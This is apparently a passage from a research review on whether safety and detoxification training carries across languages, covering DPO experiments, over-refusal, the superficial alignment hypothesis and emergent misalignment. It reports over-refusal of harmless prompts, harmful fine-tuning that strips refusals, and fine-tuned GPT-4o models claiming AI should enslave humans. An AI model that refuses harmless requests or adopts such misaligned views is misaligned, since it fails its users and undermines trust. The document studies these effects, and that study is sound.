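Neplenbroek and colleagues' study is also the closest replication of the main result. They applied DPO with the same English pairs to Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B, this time using mostly instruction-tuned versions. Toxicity fell in all four models, both in English and in the other languages.

Neplenbroek and colleagues checked whether the models still answered in the language of the prompt, which Li and colleagues had not done. Llama 3.1 did so less often after detoxification. In one example, it stopped producing toxic German by switching to another language. The two Aya models kept to the prompt's language but became less fluent. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored toxicity only on text in the prompt's language, so language switching did not create the reduction they reported. But whenever detoxification or bias reduction carried over from English,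 at least one measure of language quality got worse, and they recommended doing this training in the target language where possible. Their diversity results were better than the earlier ones, since the wording of the models' output became more varied.

They also fine-tuned the models on the same prompts with only the preferred, non-toxic continuations, which serves as a control for the DPO experiment. Toxicity went up, as it did after fine-tuning on 95,000 non-toxic comments from news websites. So DPO's reduction in toxicity did not come from extra English training or from exposure to clean text, and the rejected continuations seem to be essential.

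In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) got similarly poor results from fine-tuning on clean English text. They tuned four models on 300 neutral sentences from one language at a time and measured toxicity in seven languages on a scale from 0 to 100. English training slightly raised the average in both Aya models, from 23.0 to 25.0 in Aya Expanse and from 23.0 to 23.8 in Aya 23. Spanish training lowered it by 10 to 11 points, while Chinese training raised it by 8 to 10. On neutral prompts, English training roughly doubled Aya Expanse's toxicity.

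In a fourth model, mT5, average toxicity fell by 14 to 15 points whichever language Beniwal and colleagues trained on. A drop this uniform may reflect damage to the model's writing rather than transfer between languages, and they reported that the training worsened perplexity.

Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, concluded that safety transfers unreliably between languages, and that methods that work in English often do worse in low-resource languages. They accept that preference tuning can transfer, but how well depends on the language's resources and on how closely the model aligns it with English. They also describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language made models less safe in others. This would be expected if models use the same internal mechanisms to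 produce toxic text in different languages, since training could then strengthen those mechanisms as well as weaken them.

### How detoxification differs from refusal

Detoxification and refusal training both make a model safer, but they teach different skills. In a detoxification test, the model continues unfinished text, and any harm comes from the words it adds. It can succeed by choosing milder words or changing the subject, without judging anyone's intent. To refuse, a model has to recognize that a request is harmful, even if it is politely worded, and decline it.

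Success at reducing toxicity doesn't imply success at refusing harmful requests, or vice versa. A polite, well-organized guide to making a poison would get a low toxicity score, while a refusal that repeats the slur it objects to could get a high one.

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) measured both on the same prompts. They trained a Southeast Asian version of Llama 3 on 25,000 examples in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, so their measurements are useful here but provide little evidence about transfer from English. The first two columns below give results on unsafe prompts. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is a preference method that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

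| Training | Toxic responses | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |

The KTO model refused less often than the fine-tuned one and was less toxic. The fine-tuned model's toxicity and refusal rates add up to 108.3%, so at least 8.3% of its responses counted as both toxic and refusals. Some of these may have repeated offensive words, and the automatic classifiers may have mislabeled others. The DPO model had a low toxicity score but refused more than two thirds of the harmless prompts. It was trained only on unsafe prompts, for which a refusal was always the better response.

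Fine-tuning on good responses worked well here, although it had raised toxicity in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because the good responses to unsafe prompts were explicit refusals, which the model could imitate. The non-toxic news comments used in the earlier experiments contain no examples of how to respond to an abusive prompt.

The internal mechanisms also seem to differ. The change that reduces toxicity is spread over many neurons, whereas *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal depends on a single direction. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models only weakly connect harmful prompts in low-resource languages to what they learned about harm in English. If that connection failed, sharing toxic words between languages would not help.

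Li and colleagues did not test whether their detoxified models refused harmful requests. They contrasted their result with earlier studies of refusal, which had found limited transfer from English. A shortage of pretraining data can't fully explain the contrast, because *The Language Barrier* had reported limited transfer even to Chinese. Chinese is a high-resource language and one of the 17 in which Li and colleagues found that English-only detoxification worked.

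## Experiments with English-only refusal training

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. They tuned two models on English refusals alone and gave them harmful requests in 12 European languages. The training eliminated more than 90% of harmful answers across the other 11 languages, but harmful answers stayed fairly common in a few of them, mainly in the larger model. The researchers concluded that English-only training is insufficient, even for kinds of harm that the training data covered.

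### English refusals in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues started with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with refusals disabled. They trained each model with DPO on different parts of their dataset, RefusEU. The English-only run used 2,889 pairs, and the largest run used that many in each of the 12 languages.

The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The large languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The small ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

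| Training data | 8B, large languages | 8B, small languages | 70B, large languages | 70B, small languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six large languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Meta's released chat model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

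The evidence against English-only training comes from the 70B model. After English-only tuning, it gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. NASK, the Polish research institute that released the dataset, also links the weaker results of English-only tuning to low-resource languages, particularly in this model. In the 8B model, English-only tuning did slightly better overall than training on all 12 languages. The English-only version had an attack success rate of 6.2% in Latvian, compared with 35% for Meta's own chat model.

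The run on all 12 languages had 12 times as much data as the English one, which could explain some, but probably not all, of its advantage in the 70B model. Training on the six large languages provided six times as many pairs as English but only lowered the rate in the small languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Including the small languages lowered it to 0.8%.

Switching languages may explain part of the 8B model's success. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the request. After English-only tuning, the 8B model did so much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it switched to English, it could reuse the refusals it had just learned instead of composing one in another language. Similarly, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost always responded to the test requests with the same English refusal, and its attack success rate was at most 2%. An English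 refusal still withholds the harmful content, though the person asking may not understand it. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that making the 8B model answer in the language of the request could make it less safe.

They then tuned the 8B model on one language at a time, and English transferred best. In 7 of the other 11 languages, tuning on English pairs left fewer harmful answers than tuning on pairs in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate of harmful answers was 6.2% after tuning on English pairs and 8.1% after tuning on Latvian pairs. Tuning on Latvian pairs left the rate in English at 35.0%. Transfer was stronger between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

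Differences in data quality may account for some of this. In a manual check of 100 pairs per language, 93 of the rejected English responses were dangerous but only 57 of the German ones, so the German pairs provided a weaker contrast. However, 96 of the rejected Polish responses were dangerous, and Polish training still left a rate of 12.0% in English. English pairs may also have been the most effective at restoring refusals from Meta's original training, if Meta trained those refusals mainly in English.

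Over-refusal is a larger uncertainty. Lim and colleagues found that DPO made their Singlish model refuse most harmless prompts when the training data always favored a refusal, as RefusEU does. Krasnodębska and colleagues found almost no loss of general knowledge and also tested everyday tasks such as rephrasing a sentence, but they did not test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

*How I Aligned Your Model* tests a published RefusEU model on harmful prompts in nine non-English languages, eight of which are not in the RefusEU data. The model's average attack success rate was 0.0%, compared with 3.3% for the Llama chat model it was built on. This could mean either that refusal transferred even to Swahili and Javanese, or that the model refused nearly all prompts, harmful or not.

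Harmful training also carries over between languages. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that tuning models on about 100 harmful English examples weakened their safety in other languages.

### Fine-tuning that made models less safe

Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, got much less consistent results for a single language, Italian. They fine-tuned small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on safety data, either in English only or in English and Italian. English-only fine-tuning sometimes failed to make a model safer in Italian and made some models worse. Bilingual fine-tuning did not reliably fix this and repeatedly did worse than other methods. Safety instructions in the prompt generally helped.

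Transfer to Italian does not seem especially difficult. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiments, English-only DPO reduced the Italian attack success rate from about 65% to below 4% in both models. The fine-tuning itself may have been the problem, and another experiment shows how that can happen.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned three chat models on about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The responses came from OpenAI's o1-mini, which rarely gave harmful answers. They tested the models in ten languages, six of them absent from the training data. Attack success rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% in Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3 8B it rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, but repeated runs showed that this change could be due to chance. Llama became slightly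 safer in Italian, Swahili and Javanese, none of which were in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues traced much of the damage to the responses. An automated judge classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, such as careful discussions of controversial history or attempts to steer an unsafe role-play. The borderline responses were harmless in themselves, but they showed the models how to engage with a dangerous topic. Removing them reduced or reversed the damage, though the models still lost some math ability.

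For models that reason before answering, the language of the reasoning may also matter. In a five-week project, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (2026), Al Sahili found that safety tuning with translated reasoning worked better than English-only tuning. The translated version often did better even on English tests, so the weaknesses of English-only tuning were not limited to other languages.

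### Safety instructions in English and Japanese

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), also titled *Alignment Backfire*, reported that a safety instruction in the prompt helped in English but did harm in Japanese. The instruction did not change the models' parameters, so the experiment did not test whether safety training transfers.

Fukui simulated groups of ten agents living in a residential facility. Over 15 turns, an authority figure in the story became increasingly coercive, introducing forced intimacy and punishing those who resisted. Some, all or none of the agents received an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. Fukui then used keyword lists to score each group:

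group pathology = private thoughts + sexual content − protective speech

Each term in the score is the share of the agents' remarks that fall into that category, put on a standard scale. As more agents received the instruction, the score fell sharply in English and rose in Japanese. The Japanese result, which compared 15 groups with the instruction to 15 without it, was only modestly significant (p = 0.038), and Fukui had not predicted it. The English benefit appeared in all three model families Fukui tested, but whether the instruction backfired in Japanese depended on the model.

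This score is a poor measure of refusal. An agent could raise its group's score by naming a sexual act while objecting to it, or by expressing doubts in private. Refusals were not rarer in Japanese. At the turn that introduced forced intimacy, agents in fully instructed groups refused 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English. At a later turn, when the facility imposed silence, the instruction raised refusals from 52% to 74% in Japanese and from 62% to 75% in English.

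The Japanese refusals were mostly appeals for group members to protect one another, while English-speaking agents more often objected to a particular act or defended a particular person. Fukui argues that the Japanese appeals did little to stop the coercion. Counting refusals would not show this difference, but the simulation gives no evidence that refusal is weaker in Japanese.

### From 43 languages to 16 others

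*How I Aligned Your Model* tested transfer from many languages at once. The researchers replaced the harmful words in English prompts with labeled gaps, translated the resulting templates, and filled the gaps with words in the new language. For example, they could fill a gap labeled as an illegal substance with a drug, or with something harmless to make a matching safe prompt. The training data covered English and 43 other languages. The test prompts came from a different source and included 16 languages absent from the training data.

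The researchers first fine-tuned released chat models on refusals, answers to harmless prompts and a large amount of general instruction data, then applied DPO using pairs built from the models' own answers. The last column below averages the study's figures for the individual held-out languages.

| Model | Attack success, 43 trained languages | Attack success, 16 held-out languages | Harmless prompts refused, held-out languages |
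|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% to 1.1% | 11.0% to 2.3% | 6.9% to 5.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% to 2.8% | 15.1% to 3.3% | 2.3% to 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% to 2.0% | 16.0% to 2.1% | 4.0% to 6.8% |

Training eliminated about 88% of harmful answers in the trained languages and between 78% and 87% in the held-out ones. Apertus also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts after training. Olmo's result is less impressive because it refused six times as many harmless prompts as before. However, human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of those refusals may have been reasonable.

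Some held-out languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But the attack success rate against Llama fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known relatives, and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian, which has none among the trained languages.

Transfer was weakest in two African languages. In Apertus, attack success fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Without these two, Apertus's average attack success rate across the held-out languages would be 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for trained languages. Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training data. Before the training, Olmo may have written Amharic too poorly to give usable harmful answers.

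The transfer did not require the chat models' earlier safety training, though that training could have contributed. The same English-only training reduced average attack success across all the test languages from 14.2% to 1.5% in a version of Apertus that had only been pretrained. Even if all the remaining successful attacks were in the 16 held-out languages, the average for those languages would be below 6%.

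Because every model learned from the same multilingual safety data, the experiment can't show how much the English examples would have achieved by themselves.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Starting models | Training method | Training languages | Result in languages absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnodębska and colleagues, English-only runs | Llama 8B and 70B with refusals disabled | DPO | 1 | Harmful answers fell by more than 90% |
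| Wu and Brandao, English-only runs | Small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models | Fine-tuning | 1 | Inconsistent, with some models worse |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B chat models | Fine-tuning | 10 | Depended on the model |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chat models | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 44 | Harmful answers fell by 78% to 87% |

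One likely cause of the disagreement is how safe the models were to begin with. Krasnodębska and colleagues' models answered most harmful requests, so they had much room to improve. Zhang and colleagues' models started with attack success rates of 5.0% to 12.5%, and further training could easily damage refusals that already worked.

The choice between DPO and fine-tuning matters less than the table suggests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, fine-tuning alone reduced Llama's average attack success from 15.9% to 1.7%. The quality of the example responses better explains the differences in results. Krasnodębska and colleagues checked 1,200 of their preferred responses by hand and found that all were safe refusals, and the template researchers had a second model verify theirs. Zhang and colleagues' responses included thousands of borderline ones, and removing these improved their models.

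The number of training languages has no consistent effect across these studies. Zhang and colleagues' models got worse despite training in ten languages. English alone was enough for the smaller RefusEU model, but the larger one benefited from more languages. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same number of refusals, either all in English or spread over many languages.

The studies also used different prompts and judges, so their attack success rates are not directly comparable. The released Llama 3.1 8B chat model had an average rate of 15.9% on the template study's main test but only 3.3% on the older prompts used to check the RefusEU model, even with the same judge. The choice of languages matters too. The small languages in Krasnodębska and colleagues' study are all official languages of the European Union and have far more text online than Zulu or Hausa. Apertus still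 gave many of its harmful answers in Zulu and Hausa even after training on 44 languages.

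## Experiments with small safety datasets

Krasnodębska and colleagues used fewer than 3,000 preference pairs in their English-only run, and other researchers have trained models to refuse many kinds of harmful requests with 1,000 examples or fewer. These experiments mostly use English requests that vary in topic and wording. Their results could mean that models can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or that refusal is easy to teach.

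### Early results from 2023

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs. Only 13 of the prompts were toxic or malicious. For those, the researchers wrote responses that refused all or part of the request and explained why.

The resulting model, also called LIMA, responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. It was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was only implied. The test was small. There was also no comparison with a model trained without the 13 examples, so some of the safe responses may have had other causes.

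In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B and two other models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with varying numbers of safety examples, from 100 to 2,000. The harmful requests in these examples came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the responses, most of which were refusals. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples lowered harmfulness scores somewhat, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them sharply. Scores on three general benchmarks barely changed.

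The form of the training requests also mattered. Some models were trained on questions (how to break into a house) and others on instructions (write a guide to breaking into a house). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Safety training therefore did not transfer fully even between two ways of making the same request in English.

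### A thousand examples for reasoning models

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a safety dataset of 1,000 examples for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources, removed near-duplicates to leave 40,961, and sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and crime. They wrote a policy for responding to each category, then gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each request with the matching policy and had it write out its reasoning and a final answer.

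GPT-4o graded the results from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 by removing examples from the most common sources and categories.

They fine-tuned five models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table shows the average share of safe responses on four safety benchmarks, one of which consists of jailbreaks, and average accuracy on five tests of math, coding and knowledge.

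| Model | Safe responses, before and after | Reasoning accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.8%, 90.3% | 44.2%, 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.4%, 93.3% | 60.4%, 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7%, 94.6% | 56.3%, 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.5%, 95.6% | 70.2%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.4%, 96.1% | 74.8%, 76.1% |

Safety rose by an average of 40 percentage points, and reasoning accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points. Safety rose by 35 points on the jailbreak benchmark, so the models had learned more than how to refuse blunt requests. Because the training set deliberately covered eight broad kinds of harm, the result is good evidence that a small dataset can teach refusal across many kinds of harm, but much weaker evidence that refusal transfers to kinds the dataset leaves out.

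The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. In the two smallest models, an older dataset of 40,000 examples raised safety to only about 71%. A different selection of 1,000 examples, which GPT-4o had graded lower, raised it to 76.0% and 83.9%.

The written reasoning also mattered. Without it, the same 1,000 examples brought the smallest model to 54.1% instead of 90.3%, though the 8B model still reached 89.5%. In ordinary chat models, however, safety improved more without the reasoning (14.3 points) than with it (10.7 points). A small dataset may work best when its responses resemble what the model already produces.

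### Over-refusal

The main drawback of this training is over-refusal. Researchers often measure it with XSTest, which includes harmless prompts such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues' model, trained with 2,000 safety examples, wrongly refused or lectured on more than half of the 50 XSTest prompts they used. They suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. If every training request that mentions killing gets a refusal, a model can fit the data perfectly by refusing whenever the word appears. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reported that too many safety examples lead to refusals of harmless requests, and that adding more does not always improve safety.

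The STAR-1 models also over-refused. Two of them averaged 68.9% on XSTest, where 100% would mean no over-refusal. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests as similar but harmless ones, then added as many as 915 of these, with helpful answers, to the training data. The XSTest average rose to 78.1%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

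Explaining the refusals can do more to reduce over-refusal. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 2,000 examples, 200 of which were harmful requests with refusals. Llama 2 70B then answered only 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When each refusal in the training data began with a short reflection on the request, written by GPT-4, the model answered 96% and still complied with at most 1% of harmful requests. Training on few examples therefore doesn't have to cause over-refusal.

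### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues offered the superficial alignment hypothesis as a general explanation for why so few examples might be enough. It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later tuning mainly selects a style of response. If so, a small dataset would be enough because it only has to bring out behavior the model can already produce.

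The first evidence came from LIMA, which was tuned on only 1,000 examples. In a blind comparison, people rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts. There is also evidence that tuning can work while training very few parameters. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, trained only small add-on matrices and left LLaMA's original parameters unchanged.

Prompting can even replace tuning. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gave pretrained models general instructions and three example conversations, without changing their parameters. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B then performed about as well as their tuned chat versions, or better.

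Lin and colleagues also compared tuned and untuned models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 write a response, gave the untuned version the same text up to each token, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model chose next. That token was the untuned model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly stylistic words, along with words of apology, warning and refusal. The tuned and untuned versions differed most near the start of a response.

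These percentages understate the importance of tuning, because the untuned model was always given what the chat model had written so far. Once the chat model had begun to refuse, the untuned model only had to continue the refusal. Changing a single word near the start of a response can determine whether the model refuses or explains how to commit a crime.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the supporting evidence came mostly from chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for math, coding and other tasks. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning continued to improve. Accuracy followed a power law:

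accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of grade-school math problems after tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after tuning on 1,000 math examples. GPT-4o still preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time. A model can therefore sound like a good assistant without being good at the task.

Refusal is probably closer to formatting than to math. Refusals are short and similar across requests. The difficult part is recognizing harm, which a model may already have learned to do in pretraining. So the hypothesis could hold for refusal even if it fails for reasoning.

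### Restating the hypothesis as task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Their replacement is task complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task:

complexity(task, score) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score

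complexity(task, score | model) = length of the shortest such program when it can also use the model

information in the model = complexity(task, score) − complexity(task, score | model)

The model's own parameters do not count toward the program's length. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are very complex without a pretrained model but simple with one.

No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a compressed prompt, compressed fine-tuning examples, or the parameters of a small add-on. Their lengths put the evidence from prompting, few examples and few parameters on the same scale.

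Three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school math problems without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. A program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard 100-point scale.

The pretrained SmolLM3 3B needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best performance in math. After the developers' full post-training, lengthening programs beyond about one kilobyte hardly improved the scores of SmolLM3 or Olmo 3 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. However, the post-training data included the training sets for the math and instruction-following tests, which could explain part of the change.

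Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by including the target score in their new definition. Under this definition, reaching 72% accuracy in math can be simple and reaching 90% much more complex, so steady improvement with more data no longer contradicts the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer a 2025 argument that math tuning can't be superficial because retraining only a model's output layer doesn't teach math. In their tests, retraining only that layer produced long programs with poor scores, so its failure does not rule out short programs of other kinds.

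The restated hypothesis is clearer but also easier to satisfy, because it sets no limit on how long a program can be before the adaptation stops being superficial. Nobody has a good way to measure a task's complexity without a model. The experiments did not include refusal or any other safety task, and we can't infer what a program makes a model do from the program's length.

### Concept or habit

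A small safety dataset could teach a model something like "refuse any request that contains the word 'kill'" or something like "refuse any request that you recognize as harmful." The first rule is very simple, and the second is also simple for a model that already has a concept of harm. Either rule would lower the rate of harmful answers to blunt requests, but other prompts, such as harmless requests that contain the word "kill," can help show which one the model learned.

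| Test prompt | A model using a concept of harm | A model with a shallow habit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in innocent wording | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless request with alarming words | Answers | Refuses |
| Kind of harm missing from the training data | Refuses | Answers, unless the wording is familiar |

Several of the results are consistent with models having learned a habit of reacting to how a request is worded. LIMA did worse when malicious intent was implicit, and Bianchi and colleagues' models were sensitive to whether a request was phrased as a question or an instruction. Such a habit would also explain over-refusal of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Si and colleagues found that refusals depended less on words such as "kill" after training with reflections, though they tested this on only five prompts.

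Other results suggest that models already have a concept of objectionable content that safety training can draw on. Bianchi and colleagues' model, even when trained without safety examples, gave safe responses when asked whether it agreed with hateful claims, but it still wrote arguments for such claims when told to. It apparently recognized the claims as objectionable but had not been trained to act on this when following instructions.

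Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report the broadest effect from the least data in *Safety at One Shot*. They began with a version of Llama 2 7B that gave harmful answers to 95.2% of test requests because of earlier harmful fine-tuning. They then trained it repeatedly on a single example, a harmful request paired with a refusal. When the request concerned illegal activity, the rate of harmful answers across all categories fell to 0.6%. A request about privacy lowered the rate to 1.2%, and one about malware, the least effective, lowered it to 16.4%. A general request about bypassing security checks lowered it to zero.

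Zhang and colleagues found that the parameter update computed from a single general refusal closely resembled the average update for 256 varied safety examples. The model hadn't begun refusing everything, since training on the general example left its performance on ordinary tasks almost unchanged. One refusal about privacy can't teach a model about every other kind of harm, but Meta had already safety-trained this model, so the one example probably revived refusals it had learned before, much as about a hundred good examples can realign an emergently misaligned model. The experiment doesn't show that one refusal would be enough for a model with no earlier safety training.

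Hu, Datla and colleagues (*Alignment-Weighted DPO*, 2026) tested whether the distinction between safe and unsafe content depends on reasoning. They disabled the parts of several models that were most useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones in reasoning tasks. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activations then did no better than chance on those tasks, but it still separated safe from unsafe content almost perfectly. Hu and colleagues concluded that refusal relies on shallow cues rather than an understanding of why something is harmful.

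The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion. People can recognize that a request is cruel without working through an argument, and a model with a good concept of harm might do the same. The classifier could also have relied on differences in wording. The stronger evidence is that training with reasons worked better. Attacks succeeded against Llama 2 7B 26.0% of the time after ordinary safety tuning and 7.6% after tuning on safety examples with written reasoning. Some of this improvement came from reasoning in general, because adding reasoning to ordinary instruction data, with no safety examples, lowered the rate from 39.7% to 28.5%.

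### How easily the training comes undone

Safety learned from small datasets is also easy to remove, sometimes by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B chat models on either 256 or about 10,000 refusals. All four versions then gave no harmful answers on the test. After a little more fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions, they gave harmful answers to 60% to 86% of the test requests. The larger safety dataset offered only limited protection, mainly in Llama.

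The damage sometimes extended beyond safety. Llama also lost 14 to 16 points on a general knowledge test after being tuned on refusals and then on harmless instructions. The Qwen models lost only 3 to 5 points, so their results are better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile.

A model can stop refusing and still recognize harm, so fragile refusals don't necessarily support the habit explanation. Retraining on only 10 safety examples brought Guo and colleagues' models back to zero harmful answers. Starting each response with an apology, without any retraining, also cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained on the larger safety dataset. The apology result is weaker evidence, because opening with "I'm sorry" would probably push a model toward refusing harmless requests too.

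Guo and colleagues argue that the models still represented harm internally, but their final layers stopped turning that representation into a refusal. On this account, a small dataset can have broad effects because it connects an existing concept to a new response. The concept is durable because it comes from pretraining, but the connection is shallow and further training can easily break it.

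## Narrow fine-tuning that reverses broad misalignment

Guo and colleagues' models started refusing again after retraining on ten examples. Fine-tuning can reverse broad misalignment almost as easily. GPT-4o began praising Nazi ideology and giving violent advice after researchers fine-tuned it on code with security flaws. Fine-tuning it on about 140 examples of either secure code or correct health advice then almost eliminated this behavior.

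### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which the team first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

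The fine-tuned model also changed in ways unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some claiming that AI should enslave humans, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

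Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three controls. One learned from secure code, another learned to comply with harmful requests, and a third learned from the same insecure code, but with prompts that asked for it, for example to teach a class. None became misaligned in the same way, so Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. The insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their safety training.

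Later work qualifies the rate and the result of the third control. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked the eight questions because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for. With test questions worded like the training prompts, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o only 0.3%.

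Training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and math, and generated correct and incorrect answers to them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. The same happened with a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which was trained to follow instructions but had no safety training.

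### Finding the persona features

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know what bad car advice and insecure code have in common inside the model. The individual numbers in GPT-4o's representation of a token seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rebuild each representation by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary:

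representation ≈ sum over active features of (activation × direction)

The autoencoder in this experiment learned a dictionary of 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's representations of pretraining text, without labels. Only 64 features were active for any one token, a restriction that tends to make each feature correspond to something recognizable. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

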